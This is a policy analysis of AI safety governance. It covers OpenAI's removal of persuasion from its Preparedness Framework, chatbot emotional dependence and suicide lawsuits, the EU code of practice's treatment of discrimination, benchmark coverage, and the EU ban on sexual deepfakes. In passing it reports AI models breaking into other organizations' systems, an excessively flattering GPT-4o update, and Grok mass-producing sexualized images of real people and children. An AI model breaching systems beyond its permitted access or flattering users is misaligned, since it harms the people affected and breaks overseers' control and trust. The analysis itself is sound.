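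Mowshowitz concluded that the only technical reason to exclude persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Although it makes some sense to leave out harms that people can fix once they appear, a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps its developers, that nothing needed fixing. The harm would be gradual and in theory reversible, but the people needed to reverse it would no longer want to. Mowshowitz thinks this problem begins well below the old "critical" level.

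This argument depends on models becoming far more persuasive than those of 2025, but it applies in a small way to dependence. A user who regards a chatbot as their only real friend is unlikely to welcome a change that makes it more distant, and a company that earns money from frequent use has some reason to listen to such users.

Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category. OpenAI created this second list for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological risks on the list, although it wrote that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A risk could therefore qualify for research even if it was hard to measure. The paragraph on persuasion does not similarly explain why OpenAI left it off both lists.

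Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published the essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, though the views are their own. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A good framework would help a company avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those it cannot yet detect. They found that five companies' frameworks did best at avoiding detectable mines and largely lacked ways to avoid the ones the companies cannot yet detect.

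OpenAI's 2023 version promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", which Collman and colleagues considered inadequate when they reviewed it. The 2025 version dropped the phrase. Mowshowitz regretted the change, while Stein-Perlman welcomed it, arguing that the idea had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

Collman and colleagues took their example of "super-persuasion" from Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk in its policy but excluded it as not yet sufficiently understood. They argued that a well-supported estimate of a very low risk would justify leaving super-persuasion out, but that poor understanding does not. By that standard, OpenAI also needs an estimate to justify its omission, and it has not published one. It is not obvious how anyone would calculate one, although Collman and colleagues think even a guess is better than leaving the risk out.

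Other critics raised concerns closer to the harms that came to light later that year. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, worried about a trend of companies downgrading a risk just as their systems approach it. The medium scores fit Bogen's description, but they do not show that OpenAI removed the category to avoid a high score.

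### Suicides, lawsuits and tests for emotional reliance

Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the update made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Some testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the results of automated tests and a trial with users looked good. The company later admitted that it had no release test for this kind of flattery, and promised to treat such problems as possible reasons to block a launch. This changed its ordinary release process but not the list of Tracked Categories.

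More serious allegations followed in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. Adam had died by suicide on April 11 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits in November, four of them over suicides. The mother of a 14-year-old in Florida had already sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, in 2024.

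Raine died four days before OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the removal cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for persuasion before releasing it, but those tests did not cover what his parents describe. Keeping the category as it stood would probably not have protected him, though a category that covered emotional reliance might have led to earlier tests. OpenAI had studied emotional reliance by March 2025, but its framework did not require anyone to act on the findings before a release.

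In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The inquiry gathers information but does not impose safety rules. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month.

OpenAI then added the missing tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on October 27, 2025, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model. It reports that the update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior. In an accompanying post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people. On a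 set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new model behaved as intended 97 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its predecessor.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models. Its own experts and software judged the answers, so the figures measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good reply, not whether users become less dependent. Still, they weaken the claim that a model's contribution to dependence cannot be tested before release. Staff can give a model a conversation with a lonely user and check whether its reply encourages the user to see other people.

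Attention to emotional reliance clearly rose after April 2025, even though the framework does not cover it. Lawsuits, press coverage and regulators probably contributed more to this than any internal process. Unlike biological weapons, emotional reliance still has no threshold in the Preparedness Framework that requires OpenAI to hold back a model. Courts can make the company pay for negligence, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

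### The partial return of manipulation

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document covers four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation". It includes manipulation because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess it.

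The bar for harm is also much lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This lowers the financial threshold at least a hundredfold. For emotional dependence, the "single incident" requirement may matter more than the number of deaths. More than 50 suicides in separate homes over two years would not obviously count as one incident, although the definition is open-ended enough to include other severe harms.

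OpenAI restored manipulation only in part. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples, but does not mention emotional dependence. The document has three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, but it published tiers for most kinds of loss of control while describing those as exploratory too.

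OpenAI still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test models beforehand. Monitoring may work better for influence operations, because investigators can look for networks of accounts that spread the same material. In a private conversation, the company would have to detect distress in what the user types and respond in time.

A legal duty put a harm back on OpenAI's list about a year after the company's own criteria had excluded it. The duty also shaped how OpenAI treats that harm. The document has a heading that a regulator can point to, but OpenAI has not published a level of manipulative ability that would delay a model.

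### Whether OpenAI has revised the Preparedness Framework since

In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was doing so because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold and added monitoring. Nothing in Axios' account concerns persuasion or dependence.

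OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical capability. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists recent safety publications, shows no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9, 2026, so the 2025 version appears to have remained in force at least until then.

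The same list includes an updated Model Spec, a report on AI-enabled "false front" operations and new protections for teenagers. OpenAI has evidently kept working on manipulation and young users' safety outside the framework. The list does not show how many people do that work, or whether the cyber emergency took any of them away from it.

### Other companies' frameworks

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models able to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind, which has similar models to OpenAI's, therefore considered a threshold worth attempting. But it also requires the resulting harm to be on a severe scale, so modest harm to each of many users might still fall outside the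 threshold.

The framework from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, lists unlawful discrimination at scale among its risks, beside cyberattacks and weapons. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, considers harm from ordinary use as well as malicious use, and gives illegal discriminatory outcomes as an example. Cohere probably included discrimination partly because a business that screens job applicants with its model could be sued if the model favored men. Companies that leave discrimination out of their frameworks are choosing to do so, because they can assess it in a particular use even though it has no natural capability threshold.

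The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that frontier safety frameworks give less emphasis to some harms, including surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. OpenAI's criteria illustrate why. A fake nude picture may well count as irremediable, because it can be impossible to remove once people have copied it, but the harm is hard to express as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Surveillance can affect millions of people, but it usually grows gradually, and a government could in principle end it.

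Companies also borrow from one another. Meta proposed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable before OpenAI adopted it, as Mowshowitz notes. If more companies adopt it, several frameworks could omit slow harms for the same reason. Lawsuits over suicides and criminal laws on intimate images are less likely to exclude such harms, because neither requires thousands of victims.

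## The EU code for general-purpose AI and its list of four risks

The European code of practice that brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents lists risks that companies must always assess. Discrimination was on that list in the first draft but is missing from the final text. Yet under the AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, systemic risks can harm fundamental rights, which in the EU include the right not to face discrimination.

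### What the Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build products on one another's work.

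Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risks. They include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. Recitals guide how the Act is interpreted but impose no duties.

Suppose that hundreds of employers screen job applicants with products built on one model, and the model scores women lower because they are women. The harm concerns a fundamental right, and it spreads along the value chain. But much older and weaker models do the same, which makes it harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The dispute over the code was largely about that condition.

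### Four versions of the list

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary. A company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

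The first draft named six systemic risks. The drafters then "seesawed" on the definition, in the words of the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Where large-scale discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list, plus a new list of additional risks to consider | On the main list, though fundamental rights in general moved to the additional list |
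| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | On an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Among the examples a provider must consider when it looks for further risks |

### Why the drafters moved discrimination

The drafters acknowledged that the risks on the optional list were serious. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quotes their view that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". These other laws included the EU's privacy law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

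They also read the definition strictly: a systemic risk has to arise from a model's high-impact capabilities, and violations of rights depend more on how someone later uses the model. A biased model leads to a rejected applicant only if an employer uses it to rank people, and the outcome also depends on how the product weighs the model's answer and whether a person checks the result. The company that trained the model may control none of this. By contrast, a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous in almost any product that gives access to it.

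The drafters' other reason was convenience. In an explainer for the third draft, the chairs wrote that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting the kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". This is a plausible way to win signatures for a voluntary code, but it also copies the companies' omissions into public rules. Company policy and the public code are then no longer independent checks, because both are based on the same idea of which harms matter.

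The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other organizations and academics quoted the explainer in an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They replied that only one of the company frameworks the explainer cited set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

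### The lawmakers' letter and other objections

Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft of the code made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In a letter published on March 25, 2025, they told Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, that they had never intended this, and urged her to reject the code if necessary. Their parties ranged from the Greens to the center right. They included Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

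The lawmakers argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks a provider must assess. Capability helps determine whether a model is covered. Once it is, in the lawmakers' view, its provider must assess every significant risk to the interests named in the Act, including discrimination and election interference.

The civil society groups also worried about sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, because the third draft made those risks optional too. They warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to include. CDT added that providers had to set an unacceptable level of risk for each item on the main list but for none on the optional list.

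CDT also examined the claim that other laws would cover risks to fundamental rights. A firm that builds a hiring tool has to manage the tool's risks to those rights, because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. But that duty covers only risks the firm can reduce through the tool's design or by giving adequate technical information. If bias comes from the underlying model, the firm may be unable to remove it, and the third draft required the model's developer to share little about the training data. Many other products built on the same model fall outside the high-risk rules. The Digital Services Act requires fundamental rights assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

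Lawmakers have since weakened the drafters' argument further by delaying a main part of the protection it relied on. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Act's rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the wording supports

The definition of systemic risk poses a problem for both sides. It expressly includes fundamental rights, and the recital lists discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But the definition also contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the lawmakers' letter does not explain. Those words would have no purpose if every serious harm from a covered model counted as a systemic risk. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, but the words they adopted are still part of the definition.

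*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) considers three readings of the phrase. One reading requires the whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models. That would exclude discrimination, but it would also exclude cyberattacks and biological weapons, since older models pose some risk of those too, and the drafters' own list would be nearly empty. Another requires only that the risk come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, and discrimination easily meets that test.

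The remaining possibility is to compare levels of risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a risk could be specific to advanced models if it is significantly higher in them than in weaker ones. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that this reading fits the Act best, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and computing power.

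Whether discrimination counts then depends on evidence, which is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research where larger models with extra training on feedback showed less of some explicit biases, and other research where implicit bias grew with model size. CDT cites a study where larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. That argument is open to challenge because the definition treats a model's reach, including how widely it is used, separately from its capabilities.

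The wording therefore allows a provider to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. It gives much less support for letting the provider skip assessing that risk, as the third draft did, because a provider cannot know whether a new model discriminates more than older ones unless it checks.

### The second track in the final text

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every provider of a covered model to assess the four specified risks. The provider must also look for further systemic risks itself.

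The search begins with a list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples that providers "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment, and risks from non-consensual intimate images. The provider then checks each risk against the three conditions in the Act's definition and considers features such as how quickly the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. If a risk meets the conditions, the provider has to treat it like the four specified risks, which means analyzing it, deciding whether it is acceptable and reducing it if not.

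In the hiring example, the provider would have to consider discrimination at the start. It might then compare its model with an older one, find that both mark down women to a similar degree, and assess the risk no further because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. No provider can use that argument to avoid assessing the risk of biological weapons. Emotional dependence on chatbots, which plausibly belongs under public mental health, could be excluded in the same way as discrimination.

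Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise and doubt that providers or the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, will pay much attention to risks beyond the four listed. The code is also uneven in its detail. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, but they find that the Act falls short on the fairness of decisions made by AI agents. Still, the code changed substantially between March and July 2025, because providers must now consider discrimination before they can reject it as a systemic risk.

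It is unclear whether the second track has led any company to add a risk to its published framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the code's four specified risks. NVIDIA and Cohere both named discrimination in their frameworks, but published them before the final code appeared. A risk's absence from a published framework is also weak evidence that the company never looked for it. The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, while the public may see only a summary, so a company's reasons for rejecting a risk can stay private.

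### What existing benchmarks test

Companies need tests to assess these risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the code's categories six public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covered. Leading developers commonly used five of them, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. Together, the six had 194,955 questions.

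The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies from the code that the question tested. A question could have several labels. They first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
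| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ability | 17 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to automate AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues complain that the focus on falsehoods, bias and unreliability "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks. Critics more often make the opposite complaint, that attention to catastrophic risks displaces attention to familiar present harms. The figures from Prandi and colleagues show that coverage was lopsided, but not that fewer bias tests would have led anyone to write more cyber tests.

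The counts also exaggerate the imbalance. One benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96 percent of the bias questions, and its makers generated them from a few hundred templates. The total for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, appears to include nearly 100,000 practice questions distributed with the actual test of about 14,000. Some labels are hard to believe. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, although the exam mostly tests expert academic knowledge.

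Prandi and colleagues left out specialized and confidential tests, so their count of 17 questions on weapons does not mean that companies neglected the subject either. Their own survey of developers lists a biosecurity benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their finding that 88 percent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation is just as misleading, because they counted falsehoods and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3 percent, tested manipulation or persuasion directly.

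The 13 capabilities that Prandi and colleagues used also leave out one that is in the final code, the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Their results therefore don't show whether benchmarks test for it.

Even so, the study makes it harder to argue that the drafters dropped discrimination from the main list because nobody could measure it. When they chose the four risks, there were many public tests for bias and almost none for loss of control. A provider could run BBQ on an old model and a new one to get at least a rough idea of whether bias had increased. BBQ covers only nine protected characteristics, mostly from a Western point of view, so a good score would not rule out bias.

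### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to choose which risks to examine closely.

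The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

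In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic had covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

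Discrimination is not among the reported subjects, though the extra questions may have asked how providers searched for risks beyond the four. The early focus on security is weak evidence of crowding out, because two AI systems had just broken into other organizations and any regulator would probably have started with security. Xinhua reported that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed threats to fundamental rights, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

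The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Someone who suspects that a widely used model rates women lower could report it to the office. But bias in a model is not by itself a breach of the Act's rules on systemic risk. The AI Office would have to find that the provider had failed to look for such a risk properly, or had found one and done too little about it.

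## The EU AI Act's risk tiers and sexual deepfakes

The drafters of the code of practice defended its short list partly by pointing to the rest of the AI Act. The Act's original lists of banned and high-risk uses did not include apps that turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, although journalists had been writing about such apps since 2019. Legislators added a ban in 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualized images on a huge scale.

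### Four levels of risk

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has four levels of risk. The duties of both middle levels can apply to the same system.

| Level | What belongs there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk (Article 5) | A short list of practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | A ban |
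| High risk (Article 6) | AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | Risk management, checks on training data, documentation and human oversight |
| Transparency risk (Article 50) | Chatbots, AI-generated media and deepfakes | Duties to inform people and label content |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else, such as spam filters | No duties specific to this level |

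Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

Article 6(3) allows developers to decide for themselves that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. A program that only puts job applications into a standard format could qualify, since that is a narrow procedural task. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, so a program that profiles applicants to rank them would not qualify. Developers must document their decision and register the system in a public EU database.

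### How the lists can change

Adding a banned practice requires a new law passed by both the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, though, a new use must belong to one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

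The European Commission has to review the bans and the Annex III uses every year. It also has until August 2028 to consider whether Annex III needs new areas, according to *Article 112*, the Commission's online copy of the review clause.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was the first of these yearly reviews. It set two conditions for reviewing the bans: a practice missing from the list must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. When one member state suggested a ban on AI built to make malware, the Commission replied that existing laws seemed to cover the risk.

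Most of the member states that the Commission consulted in May 2025 saw no need to change the list of bans, noting that the bans had applied only since February and that enforcement had not begun. That is a good reason to wait before judging whether the existing bans work, but not to assume that the list is complete, because enforcing a ban on social scoring would provide no evidence about fake nudes. The Commission published the review on May 20, 2026, two weeks after negotiators had separately agreed to add a ban.

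### A nudification app under the original Act

Suppose a student uses a commercial app to turn a photo of a clothed classmate into a realistic nude. Nothing in the original Article 5 covers this. The closest item concerns AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, but the classmate has not made any decision. Annex III doesn't cover the app either, because it is not used in hiring, policing or any of the other listed areas. The Commission therefore could not have used a delegated act to make the app high-risk. High-risk status would have been an odd remedy anyway, since a company may sell a high-risk system once it has completed the paperwork and testing.

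That leaves Article 50, which would require the company to put a machine-readable mark on each picture to show that AI made it. Anyone who used the app professionally and published a deepfake would have to disclose that it was fake. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the student would not have to disclose this.

The company could have sold fake nudes and still complied with the AI Act, as long as it marked them as AI-generated. Marking guards against deception, but a girl can be humiliated by a fake nude even when all her classmates know it is fake. The labeling duties also were not due to apply until August 2026. Company policy did not help much either, because frontier safety frameworks put little emphasis on intimate images.

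### The Grok images

In late December 2025, Musk's social media platform X gained a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, quotes prompts such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". The edited pictures appeared on X, often in public replies to the women they showed.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the researchers, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of these, or 65 percent, as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. The New York Times separately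 estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

These figures do not measure how many images were fake nudes of people who had not consented. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* says the Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images in 11 Days*, the researchers did not examine the prompts or original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some pictures may show invented people, or users who edited photos of themselves.

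The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. It extrapolated this figure from roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The low end would still be almost 19,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days.

### Who acted first

X limited the feature to paying users on January 8 and 9, 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok on the weekend of January 10. On January 12, Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. X tightened its restrictions on January 14, although Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos.

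The Commission followed on January 26 with an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In February, Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry under EU privacy law, which governs what a company may do with photos of identifiable people. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices the same month, in a criminal investigation that included sexual deepfakes.

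Regulators could thus act under other laws almost immediately, while the AI Act contributed very little. But those laws had limits. An earlier Digital Services Act case against X, opened in December 2023, took two years to produce a fine. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the €120 million fine was for breaches of transparency duties, such as misleading "blue checkmarks", so it was unrelated to Grok's images.

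A small website that sells fake nudes to private customers would also escape the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, which fall on very large platforms. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, supported adding a ban to the AI Act partly because the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread rather than how people make them.

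### The ban in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. It did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the ban's later addition to the scandal, pressure from regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. Parliament's main groups struck a deal in March, and Parliament and the Council agreed on a final text in May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, and the ban applies from December 2.

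The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. The company behind the student's app would break the law because making fake nudes is the app's purpose. The maker of a general image generator, such as Grok, would break it only if users can get such images predictably and repeatedly without significant technical changes and the maker lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters on requests and results. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

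The ban does not cover everything that caused the outrage. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people unless the pictures reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. The ban would therefore usually not cover a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, a common request from Grok's users. The ban on using such systems also applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting for purely personal reasons. It probably does not cover the student, whose conduct remains a matter for criminal law.

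Some digital rights groups worry that the ban is too broad in other respects. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, warns that companies may respond by filtering lawful material, such as consensual adult content or information about sexual health. The groups accept that the harm is severe, but argue that the law should focus more on consent than on which body parts a picture shows.

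It is too early to judge the ban's effect. On December 3, a day after the ban began to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

### The postponed duties for high-risk uses

The same regulation postponed the Act's main protections against discrimination. The duties for Annex III uses will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The official reason is that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities, so companies would have struggled to comply.

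A woman rejected by a biased hiring program in early 2027 can still sue under discrimination law. But the program's developer will not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data or human oversight, which might have prevented the bias or helped her prove it. EDRi adds that the delay rewards developers for selling early, because systems already on the market by the deadline can escape the duties unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also no longer requires developers who use the Article 6(3) exemption to give their reasons in the public database.

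The package banned sexual deepfakes and delayed protections against discrimination by 16 months, but the dates do not support the conclusion that concern about deepfakes crowded out concern about discrimination. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, about a month before the Grok scandal, for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. EDRi makes a more careful argument, that a "headline ban" could make a package that weakens the Act look as if it protects rights. The ban may have made the package easier to vote for, but EDRi does not show that the package would have failed without it.

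EDRi also objects to what it calls a "selective recognition of harms". Police and migration authorities may still use AI that is supposed to read people's emotions, and EU companies may export systems they cannot sell within the EU. EDRi thinks both problems deserve urgent attention, but neither has produced pictures that millions of people saw in the same week. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect a legislature with a crowded agenda to favor the more dramatic problems.

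### A missed warning or a working system

Legislators had plenty of warning about sexual deepfakes. In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that digitally undressed women in photos, as Grok did six years later. That autumn the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 percent of them as pornography made without consent. In October 2020 the same company, by then called Sensity, reported that users of a Telegram bot had made and shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

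The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, in April 2021. A study for the European Parliament that July suggested clarifying which deepfake practices the Act should prohibit, and raised the option of treating deepfake technology as high-risk. In September 2023, during the negotiations, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had circulated fake nudes of them. Legislators had clearly thought about deepfakes, but as a form of deception, and the Act they adopted in 2024 required only that deepfakes be labeled.

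This choice has a reasonable defense. In May 2024, a month before they signed the AI Act, the same institutions adopted a directive on violence against women. It requires member states to criminalize sharing fake sexual images of someone without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. A negotiator could sensibly have thought that sexual abuse belonged in criminal law and that a law on products did not need to cover it again. When it became clear from Grok that the tools themselves were a problem, legislators changed the Act within seven months, which is fast for the EU.

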